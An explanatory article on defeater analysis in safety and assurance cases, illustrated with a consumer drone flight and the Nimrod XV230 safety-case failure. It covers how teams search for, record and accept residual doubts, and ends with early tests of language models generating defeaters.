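# Defeater analysis in safety cases: showing that threats were considered and residual risk was accepted

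## Safety cases and the doubts that can defeat them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for railways, nuclear plants, medical devices, military equipment and oil and gas installations, and a regulator must often accept the case before the system may operate. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments of the same form about security or any other critical property. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the form to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument explaining how the design and the tests combine to make the system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise that argument around explicit claims.

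A safety case's argument can look complete and still be wrong. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may not hold. Defeater analysis means finding such reasons, investigating them and deciding what to do about each one.

### One drone flight, taken apart

*A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to show all the parts of a safety case. A pilot wants to fly a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a consumer drone, for 16 minutes while keeping it within sight. The weather service reports gusts of up to 6 m/s, temperatures in the mid-20s °C, unlimited visibility and no rain. According to the manufacturer, the drone can fly in winds of up to 10 m/s and temperatures between −10 and 40 °C, and a full battery lasts up to 34 minutes.

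The top claim, which the whole case has to establish, is that this drone can make this flight safely. Five subclaims support it: rain, visibility, temperature, gusts and battery are each within the drone's limits. The evidence is the weather report, the manual and the pilot's flight plan. The inference is the step from the five subclaims to the top claim.

Five acceptable conditions make the flight safe only if no sixth condition can bring the drone down. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of statement a side claim, which justifies a step of the argument, here by asserting that the list is complete. Hunter and colleagues cut a much longer list of hazards to these five to keep their example short, so a real case would have to argue the side claim with some care.

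The Mini 4 Pro satisfies every item in the safety case. The case fails for a second drone, a $50 DEERC D20 flown in gusts of 8 m/s. The D20's manual contains a warning against flying in wind but no figure, so Hunter and colleagues assume a limit of 3 m/s, which the gusts exceed. That problem is visible without a defeater. Defeaters are useful for the Mini 4 Pro, because its case shows no such failure.

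| Part of the case | For the Mini 4 Pro | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drone can make this flight safely | Wind shear at the planned altitude is more than the drone can handle |
| Evidence | The manual gives a limit of 10 m/s | The tests behind that figure left out turbulent wind |
| Inference | All five conditions are within limits, so the flight is safe | Wind drains the battery, so conditions that are harmless one at a time may be dangerous together |
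| Side claim | The five conditions are the only hazards that matter | Radio interference is missing from the list |

The wind-shear defeater comes from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). The turbulence and battery-drain defeaters adapt examples that the same group collected in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). Hunter and colleagues name radio interference as a factor in many reported drone incidents.

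### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Safety engineers adopted the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways to attack a piece of reasoning. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, while an undercutting defeater questions whether the claim follows from its support (Rushby, 2020, *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*). Other writers later added undermining defeaters, which question the support itself. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) says that rebutting defeaters attack claims, undercutting defeaters attack inference rules and undermining defeaters attack evidence.

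In the drone case, wind shear rebuts the claim that the flight is safe, because the flight is unsafe if wind shear is present. The missing turbulence tests undermine the 10 m/s figure by making it less trustworthy. Battery drain undercuts the inference, because all five subclaims can be true and the conclusion still false. Radio interference rebuts the side claim that the list is complete. The inference to the top claim depends on that side claim, so radio interference undercuts the inference too.

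The three kinds of defeater call for different repairs. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the drone will crash. Undermining and undercutting defeaters only remove a reason to think it won't, so the drone may still be safe. Better evidence can answer an undermining defeater, and a stronger side claim can often answer an undercutting one. If a rebuttal of the top claim is true, the drone, the flight or the claim has to change.

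Real defeaters do not always fit neatly into one type. Suppose the manual's wind limit ignores the ageing of the airframe. Gohar and colleagues class this as a problem with the evidence. It could equally be called an undercutting defeater, because the figure is correct for a new drone and the mistake is applying it to an old one. Usage also varies. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for inadequate evidence as well as for bad inference. Choosing the wrong label does little harm, provided the record names the part of the case that the defeater challenges.

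### Hazards and defeaters

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a gust beyond what the drone can withstand. A defeater is a weakness in the safety argument. Rushby (2017) pairs the two in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* as "hazards to the system and defeaters to the argument". Engineers use fault tree analysis, a standard safety engineering technique, to work out which events could combine to produce a hazard. They use defeater analysis to question whether there is good reason to believe that the fault tree is complete.

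A defeater and a hazard can each exist without the other. If nobody tested the Mini 4 Pro in turbulence, the case has a defeater, but the drone may cope with turbulence well. A case can also list strong gusts as a hazard and have no weakness at that point in the argument, because it shows that the pilot will not fly in them.

Hazards and defeaters still often lead to each other. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) uses the presence of a hazard as his example of a rebutting defeater, since it would contradict a claim that the system is safe. When an accident report reveals a hazard that nobody had listed, it also defeats the side claim that the list was complete and casts some doubt on the method that produced it.

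Using doubts about the argument to find hazards is probably more useful than using hazards to find doubts. One example in *Defeater Cards* is a drone that has to detect other aircraft while flying beyond the pilot's sight. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors gives redundancy, because each sensor makes up for the errors of another. The defeater is that when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies their shared errors. This objection to the reasoning reveals a physical hazard, which is that the drone may detect another aircraft late or not at all. In the example, evasive manoeuvres were late in two of eight test flights.

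### Why supporting evidence is not enough

Nobody can know for certain that the drone flight will be safe. As Rushby puts it, that would take omniscience, and the best people can achieve is well-justified belief. To decide how good the justification has to be, he turns to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge.

Philosophers since Plato have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which a belief is justified and true but does not seem to amount to knowledge. Bertrand Russell had already given an example of this kind. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She had ordinary evidence for her belief, but she did not consider whether the clock was running. Rushby remarks that a safety case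 with the same gap would be criticised for it.

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, Peter Klein, and Marshall Swain developed one repair between 1969 and 1974, which requires that the justification have no defeaters. This is too strict. Suppose someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother claims that Tom is away and that his identical twin was in the library, which would defeat the belief that Tom is the thief. But the mother has dementia and there is no twin, so her claim is itself defeated. The requirement therefore has to become "no undefeated defeaters", and philosophers have argued ever since about where the chain of defeaters ends.

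Philosophers want a definition of knowledge, which includes truth, but engineers have only the justification to work on. Rushby therefore keeps only the criterion of indefeasibility. A justified belief is indefeasible when there is no new information, or more realistically none that anyone can imagine, that would make people withdraw it. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the short form as "no credible new information would change the judgement".

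Compare that with simply asking for good evidence. Evidence can agree with a claim and tell us almost nothing about it, because it would have looked the same had the claim been false. One measure of this that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

where *p* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Take the claim that the drone is safe in gusts of 6 m/s, and some invented numbers. A hundred good flights in still air are likely either way, say 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.97 if it is false, which gives a weight of about 0.01. A set of good flights in strong gusts might have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, which gives about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on real evidence. The benefit comes from having to ask the second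 question at all.

Rushby separates "graduated" defeat, where there is too little of a good kind of evidence, from "noetic" defeat, where something fundamental is wrong or missing. Having too few tests is a graduated problem, which more tests reduce. The problem is noetic if the tests were run on a different version of the software from the one in the drone, because they then have no value for this drone, however many are run. Rushby's criterion is that engineers should manage graduated defeaters and eliminate noetic ones.

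It also constrains the inferences. Many safety cases accept steps in which the subclaims strongly suggest the conclusion without entailing it. Rushby argues that every such step leaves a gap for a defeater, so he wants the subclaims and the side claim together to entail the conclusion. One objection is that nobody can rule out unknown unknowns, so any list of hazards may be incomplete. He replies that the safety case should state "these are all the hazards" as a side claim and support it with evidence about the search, such as the method the analysts used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past.

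This replaces a vague doubt about the whole argument with a single claim, backed by specific evidence, that a reviewer can challenge. That seems a real improvement, although it depends on the search being sensible. It does not make the list complete, and Rushby does not claim that it does. He says the whole approach needs a space of possibilities that people can know and enumerate. He thinks conventional aircraft meet that condition, but that it is harder to meet for self-driving cars on a busy freeway, or for software with an opaque internal structure produced by machine learning.

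The word "credible" limits which objections a case must answer. Without it, a reviewer could hold up any system indefinitely by inventing far-fetched objections. Rushby expects these to be quick to dismiss once a case is nearly finished, because the case already records why similar objections failed. The criterion also allows some doubt to remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this will always happen, but they ask that people know about the remaining doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about them.

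### Confirmation bias and the written objection

A traditional safety case contains only reasons in favour. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that people have to judge whether the evidence, assumptions and reasoning in such a case are sound, and that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. The people who write a safety case are badly placed to resist this bias because their job is to build support for the system. For example, an engineer asked for evidence that a drone copes with wind will present flights in which it coped.

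*CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on finding defeaters with language models, cites the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft as its example of what can happen when people focus only on proving a claim. Outside reviewers are a good defence against this, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby they are usually involved only occasionally and mostly near the end, when design changes are expensive.

Developers are therefore advised to look for defeaters throughout the work and write them down. The search changes the task from "show that this is true" to "what if this is not true?". Recording an awkward objection makes it harder to forget, because someone has to answer it in writing and later reviewers can judge the answer. For this reason, Rushby wants challenges and responses to stay in the case. Gohar and colleagues add that a rejected objection can be as informative to an auditor as an accepted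 one. Eliminative argumentation, a related method, goes further and argues for a claim by removing the reasons to doubt it.

There is little evidence on how well defeater analysis works. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" with their ideas in training engineers and in research projects, and Gohar and colleagues leave user studies of their taxonomy and defeater cards to future work. Teams can also record defeaters just for show. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work", and they warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills the record with easy objections and leaves out the serious ones. A long list of defeaters therefore proves little unless someone checks its contents.

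### What can become of a defeater

A defeater starts as a doubt that someone has noted and nobody has yet investigated. If investigation shows it to be true, the investigators have sustained it. From there the drone examples could end in any of four ways:

- Investigators refute a defeater by showing it to be false, as when trial flights in 6 m/s gusts show that the battery still has ample reserve after 16 minutes.
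- The team overcomes a defeater by changing the system, its use or the argument, for instance by keeping the flight below the altitude where the wind shear begins.
- The people responsible accept a defeater that they cannot fully resolve as a residual doubt, with a stated justification and only if the risk it leaves behind is small enough.
- A defeater stays active as long as nobody has refuted it, overcome it or accepted it.

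According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a single active defeater, meaning a potential defeater that nobody has dismissed or accepted, leaves an Assurance 2.0 safety case incomplete and its top claim unsupported.

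## Accepting a risk knowingly and carrying it in ignorance

People can refute, overcome or accept a defeater only after someone has noticed it, and some defeaters go unnoticed. The same is true of hazards. If "threat" covers both, any threat to a safety case is in one of four states: refuted, overcome, accepted or unnoticed.

| State | In the drone case | What the team can show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
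| Found and resolved | Trial flights show that the wind does not drain the battery too far | The doubt and the flight results |
| Found and accepted with reasons | A gust could exceed the forecast, and the team accepts this because the drone stays over an empty field | The doubt, the reasons and the decision |
| Found and left undecided | An engineer notes that the wind tests left out turbulence, and nobody follows it up | A note |
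| Never found | Nobody thinks about the radio mast next to the field | Nothing |

A team carries a risk knowingly if it has examined the risk and accepted it with reasons. It carries a risk in ignorance if nobody looked for the source, or if someone found the source but nobody decided what to do about it. The turbulence example counts as ignorance even though the engineer knew about the risk, because the drone flies in the same wind, under the same limits, as it would have if the engineer had never written the note.

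In their 2020 manifesto for Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby treat both kinds of ignorance alike. A case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or doubts that people know about "but have not consciously addressed". If nobody has looked into turbulence, a turbulence test would provide credible new information that could change the judgement, and nobody can predict the result. The same is true of the radio mast, for which there is not even a note.

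### What a record has to contain

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to document the search for defeaters, and the answers to them, as an essential part of the case. They compare this to the hazard log, the running list of hazards that safety engineers keep. An entry in a log is only a start, though, because a threat can sit there for years with a number and a title. For the turbulence doubt, a record that shows a conscious decision would need roughly the following:

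- The doubt in specific terms, with the part of the case it challenges. "The manufacturer's tests left out turbulence, so the 10 m/s limit may be too high" is something an engineer can investigate. "Wind data may be unreliable" isn't.
- What someone did to investigate it and what they found.
- The decision and the reasons for it. If the team accepts the doubt, the reasons have to cover how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
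- Who decided, when, and what would reopen the question, such as a plan to fly near cliffs.

The last item goes beyond the manifesto, but decisions tend to stay in force after the people who made them have left. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) cites the ministry's high staff turnover and the poor corporate memory of large organisations as reasons to keep structured written records of safety decisions.

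Ordinary slips of reasoning, such as arguing from one instance to all, do not need an entry. Assurance 2.0 uses standard argument templates to prevent them, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not record them.

### Two companies with the same fault

Suppose two companies fly the same model of drone over farmland, and on one flight in 2,000 (an invented figure) a battery connector works loose and the drone falls. Company A found the fault in bench tests, could not eliminate it and accepted the risk. Company B never looked at the connector. The true risk is the same, which is one argument for a regulator to treat the two companies the same.

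But the regulator cannot see the true risk. Company A can show test results that point to about one fall in 2,000 flights. Company B's file does not mention connectors, and for all anyone there knows the rate could be one in 20, so approving Company B means accepting the whole range of possible rates.

Company A can also act on what it knows, so the two companies' risks, though equal on the day of the decision, probably won't be equal a year later. At 10,000 flights a year, Company A should expect about five falls, so it can insure against them and decide whether the business is still worth running. It can tell the farmers, keep the drones away from roads and inspect the connectors every 50 flights. It can also notice when its estimate is wrong. Three falls in the first 1,000 flights would happen only about 1% of the time at the rate it accepted, so they would be a good reason to stop flying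 and reopen the decision. Company B could see the same three falls and blame the pilots.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions monitoring a system in operation as one way to manage doubts about the environment it will be deployed in. Monitoring works much better when someone has already written down what to watch for.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the Nimrod crash, gave a speech to nuclear engineers in 2017 called *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Drawing on the safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, he said that no system is absolutely safe and that developers normally release systems with limitations. A safety case should therefore argue that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe. Of the two companies, only Company A can argue that its connector's risks are controlled.

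Knowing about a risk does not make it acceptable. If Company A writes the fault down and then does nothing, the farmer underneath is no better off. Kelly also warns of the "apologetic safety case", which Haddon-Cave quotes as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Teams write these to avoid an expensive redesign. The regulator may well refuse permission after examining Company A's reasons, but it can at least examine them. The danger is that a regulator will simply count admitted faults, find one for Company A and none for Company B, and so reward Company B for not looking.

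### What an empty search is worth

Company B might answer that it did look for defeaters and found none. This is evidence that none exist only to the extent that the search would have found any that existed.

In a hypothetical set of 100 systems, 30 have a fatal flaw. A search catches 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. It finds 24 of the flawed systems and misses 6, so 6 of the 76 systems that come back clean are flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a system is flawed from 30% to 6/76, or about 8%.

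If the search instead catches only 10% of the flaws, it finds 3 and misses 27. Of the 97 systems in which it finds nothing, 27 are flawed, or about 28%. A team whose search finds nothing can truthfully report that, but it has learned almost nothing about whether its system is flawed, because the chance was already 30% before the search.

In general, if *f* is the chance of a flaw before the search and *d* is the share of flaws that the search catches, then

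$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)}$$

The Kemeny and Oppenheim measure gives the same ranking. An empty result is certain if the system has no flaw, and if it has one, the probability is 0.2 for the good search and 0.9 for the poor one. The measure therefore gives an empty result a weight of about 0.67 from the good search and 0.05 from the poor one.

A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. If an independent search would catch 80% of the remaining flaws and it finds none, the chance of a flaw falls from 8% to under 2%. If the same people repeat the search with the same blind spots, the chance stays at 8%, even if a second clean report feels reassuring.

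A reviewer cannot infer *d* from the result, because a report of "no defeaters found" looks the same whether the search catches 80% of flaws or 10%. The reviewer has to estimate *d* from other things, such as the method, the people, the time they spent and their record on earlier systems. Even the good search in this example leaves an 8% chance of a fatal flaw, which few regulators would accept for an aircraft.

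Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a cautious default for tools that help teams decide where to focus. The tool would slightly lower the confidence in a subclaim until someone has tried to refute it, just as it would lower the confidence in a subclaim with an undefeated defeater.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. According to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, fire and smoke warnings came eleven minutes after the refuelling, and the last radio contact was five minutes after the first warning. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

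In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. His executive summary, which a training firm reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, also covers the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and, according to Aerossurance, cost £400,000.

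The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Haddon-Cave traces the design flaws to a hot-air duct fitted in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989. The fleet had therefore flown with all three for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began. The flaws also lay dormant while the aircraft built up its record, so the record could not rule them out. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as well, but Haddon-Cave said in his speech that these did not ring alarm bells.

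BAE Systems did find the hazard that mattered. The hazard log had an entry for a fire caused by the duct, numbered H73. But the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and many of the entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was both open and unclassified. (The two groups overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up to 70%.)

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. He also reported that the project team signed the work off without reading the company's reports carefully, and that QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting and later signed off without having read any of the reports. In his 2017 speech he added that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint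 session on a warm afternoon. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems apologised and acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures.

At that point H73 was found and undecided. The project team then worked through the outstanding hazards and rated it "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said they had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. On paper, H73 had moved to "found and accepted". But Haddon-Cave judged the basis for these ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The rating did not amount to knowing acceptance, because nobody had done the examination it was supposed to rest on. A reviewer therefore needs to see the investigation behind a rating as well as the rating itself.

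The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment, even though fuel and hot pipes were close together there. BAE Systems had not involved the RAF personnel who operated and maintained the aircraft, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed. In November 2004, while the work was still unfinished, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

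Part of the explanation is that spending cuts and repeated reorganisation drew the project team's attention away from the safety case, as Haddon-Cave describes in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The Ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 review had warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's airworthiness. In the notes of a meeting that September, the review's concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

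Haddon-Cave believes that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. Judgements like this are easier to make after a crash, and nobody can test them. His is more convincing than most because hazard H73 was already in the log, so the engineers did not have to imagine anything exotic.

### The objection from unknown unknowns

A sceptic can argue that no search finds unknown unknowns, so every acceptance is partly ignorant, and the two companies with the loose connector differ only in degree. The wording of the manifesto seems to support this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case loses its indefeasibility when there *may be* doubts that nobody knows about. Such doubts are always possible, so no case could pass if the wording is read literally.

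The arithmetic partly supports the sceptic. If 25 of the earlier 100 systems have a familiar kind of flaw and 5 have a kind that the search cannot detect, a search that catches 80% of the familiar flaws misses 5 of those and all 5 of the others. Then 10 of the 80 systems that pass are flawed, or 12.5%, compared with 8% in the earlier calculation. If the search caught every familiar flaw, 5 of the 75 systems that passed would still be flawed, or 6.7%, and more searching of the same sort could not lower that figure. The chance that a system has an undetectable flaw would rise from 5% before the search to 6.7% after it, because the search removes only systems with familiar flaws.

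The reply depends on the word "credible". Elsewhere in the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby ask only that no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion. Defeating a safety case therefore takes some reason to think that the search missed something, not just the abstract possibility that it did. The Nimrod safety case gave several such reasons, including unread reports and mechanics whom nobody had asked. Rushby's side claim about completeness, which is supported by evidence about the search, fits this reading.

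The manifesto has an example of what to do when a team cannot support that side claim. Bloomfield and Rushby build an argument about reliability that depends on probabilities estimated by experts. The estimates might not be valid, and the experts might not give the same ones again. Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure that these are the only reasons for doubt, so they add a third item called "other doubts", with no evidence behind it. They treat the step as falling short of a deduction, and readers can see where the argument is incomplete.

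A team can also claim less. Bloomfield and Rushby describe someone who is 90% confident that a system reaches level 3 on a four-level scale of safety integrity. With some more modelling and assumptions, that person might be 99% confident that it is better than level 2. Similarly, the drone pilot can claim only that the flight is safe over an empty field. This helps particularly against unknown threats, because a drone that falls on an empty field is unlikely to hurt anyone, whatever made it fall.

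None of this removes the 6.7%, and a real case is worse because nobody knows the figure. The example assumes 5 undetectable flaws, but a real team cannot find out by searching how many it has. Part of the objection therefore still holds, since a team knowingly accepts only the doubts it has named and examined. For everything else, it relies on the quality of the search, limits on how the system is used, and noticing trouble early. It has less to rely on when the system is of a new kind and has no accident history to guide the search.

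The amount of ignorance matters, even if the sceptic is right that some is unavoidable. In the example, better searching reduced the chance of a flaw from 30% to 6.7%, which is a large difference to the people who have to fly. The sceptic's objection also does not excuse anyone for a threat that was already in the log, as H73 was when the project team signed.

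## How to search for defeaters

A team that looks only where it already has worries will overlook the rest of the argument. A more thorough search has five steps:

1. Walk through the argument and question every claim, side claim, assumption, inference and item of evidence.
2. Compare the argument with the findings of the hazard analysis.
3. Go through a checklist of defeaters that other projects have met.
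4. Ask several people to list their concerns alone, before they meet.
5. Stop according to a rule that the team wrote down before it started.

This is one reasonable arrangement, not a standard. Gohar and colleagues report that some organisations do a single round of defeater analysis, while others return repeatedly to the riskiest parts. The search uses several steps because each one misses some kinds of defeater.

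### Walking through the argument

The walk starts at the top claim and goes down to the evidence, with a set question for each kind of element. For the Mini 4 Pro's 16-minute flight it might go like this:

| Element | Question | A defeater it could turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the battery will last | What would make this false? | The battery is three years old and no longer holds a full charge |
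| Evidence: the weather report | How could this be wrong, or about something else? | The weather station is 20 km from the field |
| Inference: all five conditions are within limits, so the flight is safe | Could everything below be true and the conclusion false? | Conditions are within limits at take-off but not ten minutes later |
| Side claim: the list of hazards is complete | What is missing, and how did the team make the list? | Nothing on the list covers other aircraft |
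| Assumption: the pilot can see the drone | What is the team taking for granted? | The drone passes in front of a low sun |

This step is the best for finding gaps between the parts of a case. People are more likely to ask whether the battery will last than whether a measurement at take-off supports a conclusion about the whole flight.

Its main weakness is that people react to what is on the page, and only the question about completeness points them to things the argument never mentions. The walk is also tiring. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automated review, reports that an air traffic control safety case can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers question the later pages less keenly than the early ones, so it helps to split the argument between several people and to give the most important steps to someone who did not write them.

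### Bringing in the hazard analysis

HAZOP and STPA are two widely used methods of hazard analysis. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team takes each part of a design and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to what that part should do. For example, when the team applies "late" to the drone's radio link, it asks what happens if a command arrives after two seconds.

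STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) treats the system as a set of controllers that give commands. For each command, analysts ask how harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. For example, many drones climb to a set height before they fly home, so a "return home" command is dangerous when the drone is under a bridge.

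Both methods produce hazards, which the team must then turn into defeaters by checking where the argument addresses each finding. If the drone's safety case never mentions bridges, the finding defeats the side claim that the list of hazards is complete. If the case does mention them, the team checks whether the evidence covers the situation the analysts had in mind. The team should also check the analysts' assumptions, because a HAZOP of last year's design may not apply to this year's drone.

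Hazard analysis finds physical dangers that a reader of the argument would miss, but it will not detect circular reasoning in the argument.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, observe in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that many published defeaters are simply failure conditions, such as a loss of power. They ask how the search for defeaters relates to hazard analysis, whether it adds to safety analysis or replaces it, and at what cost. The challenge is fair, because engineers who spend a week on "unless the power fails" are repeating work that belongs in the hazard analysis, probably with a weaker method. It makes more sense to finish the hazard analysis first, then look for defeaters in the links between its findings and the argument.

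### A checklist from published safety cases

A checklist reminds people of defeaters that others have already met. The most developed one is the 2025 taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 that contained publicly available safety arguments. Many papers had part of a safety case but no defeaters, so the researchers excluded these and added their own arguments for small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers, which they list in an online dataset.

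Two members of the group then independently labelled each new kind of defeater they found in the material, a technique known as open coding. They compared labels, merged overlapping ones and agreed on seven categories. All the examples below come from the group's work on drones.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning is faulty | The forecast gives gusts of 17.9 m/s and the limit is 18, but forecasts are not that precise |
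| Contextual | Something fails or changes in operation | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete | The training data for a wind model left out the effect of tall buildings |
| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong, unclear or out of date | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | The design has a built-in weakness | A short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
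| Adversarial | Someone causes the failure deliberately | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge runs out, or the world is random | Random turbulence defeats the obstacle avoidance |

The first category is the most detailed, with 18 kinds of fallacy that the group took from a 2006 taxonomy by William Greenwell and colleagues. Several would be easy to miss in a long document. One is the fallacy of composition, such as arguing that a flight will succeed because the battery is new.

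Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on a safety case for a system that automatically authorises drone flights using the mission details, the weather and the operator's qualifications. This is a weak test, because they had written that safety case themselves and had built the taxonomy partly from their own drone arguments. There has been no user study, so there is no evidence yet that engineers find more defeaters with the taxonomy than without it.

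They also warn that fixed categories may limit people's creativity and that a taxonomy of past defeaters can reinforce familiar patterns. A checklist is weakest for a new kind of system, where familiar patterns help least. The "uncertainty" category covers unknown unknowns, but nobody can investigate its example, which is that "an unforeseen phenomenon" confuses the obstacle detector.

### Listing concerns alone

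It is better for people to write their own lists of defeaters before they meet, because the first person to speak tends to set the topic. If the chief engineer begins with the battery, the next half hour may well be about batteries, and a technician with a doubt about the software may decide not to raise it.

Who searches for defeaters matters as much as the method they use. The drone's pilot and the person who charges its batteries know things that the safety case's author does not. BAE Systems left such people out of its work on the Nimrod.

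Separate lists bring out minority concerns and local knowledge, but they cannot reveal something that everyone on the team takes for granted. Merging the lists is slow because people describe the same doubt in different words, but it also shows how much two lists overlap, which gives a rough idea of how much both people missed.

### When to stop

Without a stopping rule, a search for defeaters ends when time or money runs out. A team could instead decide when to stop by trying to estimate how many defeaters it has not yet found.

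Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. Later they catch some more and see what share of the second catch has tags. If the two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ defeaters and *m* defeaters are on both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the drone's pilot lists 12 defeaters and the maintenance engineer lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The engineer found half of the pilot's defeaters, so perhaps the engineer found half of all defeaters, which would make the total 20. Together they found 16 different defeaters, so about 4 are still missing.

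Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, tried to estimate the total number of defeaters from lists produced by ChatGPT and Gemini. He estimated a total of about 70 from an overall list of 40, and about 30 from the 20 most important ones. He called the result speculation and "not meaningful", and offered it only as a hint of how such an estimate could work.

His caution is justified because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If the pilot and the engineer had taken the same training course, they might agree on 9 defeaters instead of 6. The estimated total would then be 13.3, and they would have found 13, so the search would look almost finished. But the extra agreement may only mean that they have the same blind spots. Bloomfield sees the same problem with language models, which learn from similar data.

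The estimate also depends on what counts as the same defeater. The pilot may have written "the battery is not fully charged" and the engineer "the charger is faulty". If the team counts these as two defeaters instead of one, the overlap falls from 6 to 5, and the estimated number still missing rises from 4 to 7.

An estimate like this can show that a search is far from complete, but it is poor evidence that a search is finished. A practical stopping rule therefore needs other conditions as well. For the drone, the team might agree to stop when:

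- someone other than its author has questioned every element of the argument
- every finding of the hazard analysis has a place in the argument or an entry in the list of defeaters
- every category on the checklist has either an entry or a written reason for having none
- two further reviewers, both new to the case, have each failed to find a defeater that would change the decision.

The last condition matters most, since new reviewers are the best available test for shared blind spots. The number two is arbitrary, and a passenger aircraft would need a much stricter rule. No published study seems to have tested any such rule on real safety cases. Writing the rule down in advance still helps, because a team that stops early then has to admit it. If the system or its use changes, the team should restart the search for the affected parts.

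### Early tests of language models

Searching for defeaters by hand is slow, but language models can produce a long list of possible ones in seconds. Researchers have been testing the models on this task since 2024.

The first GPT-4 Turbo study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, asked the model 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation, such as which types of defeater exist. Two experts marked the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40, which the researchers compared to a grade of A. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. Answering such questions correctly also doesn't show that the model can find defeaters in a real case.

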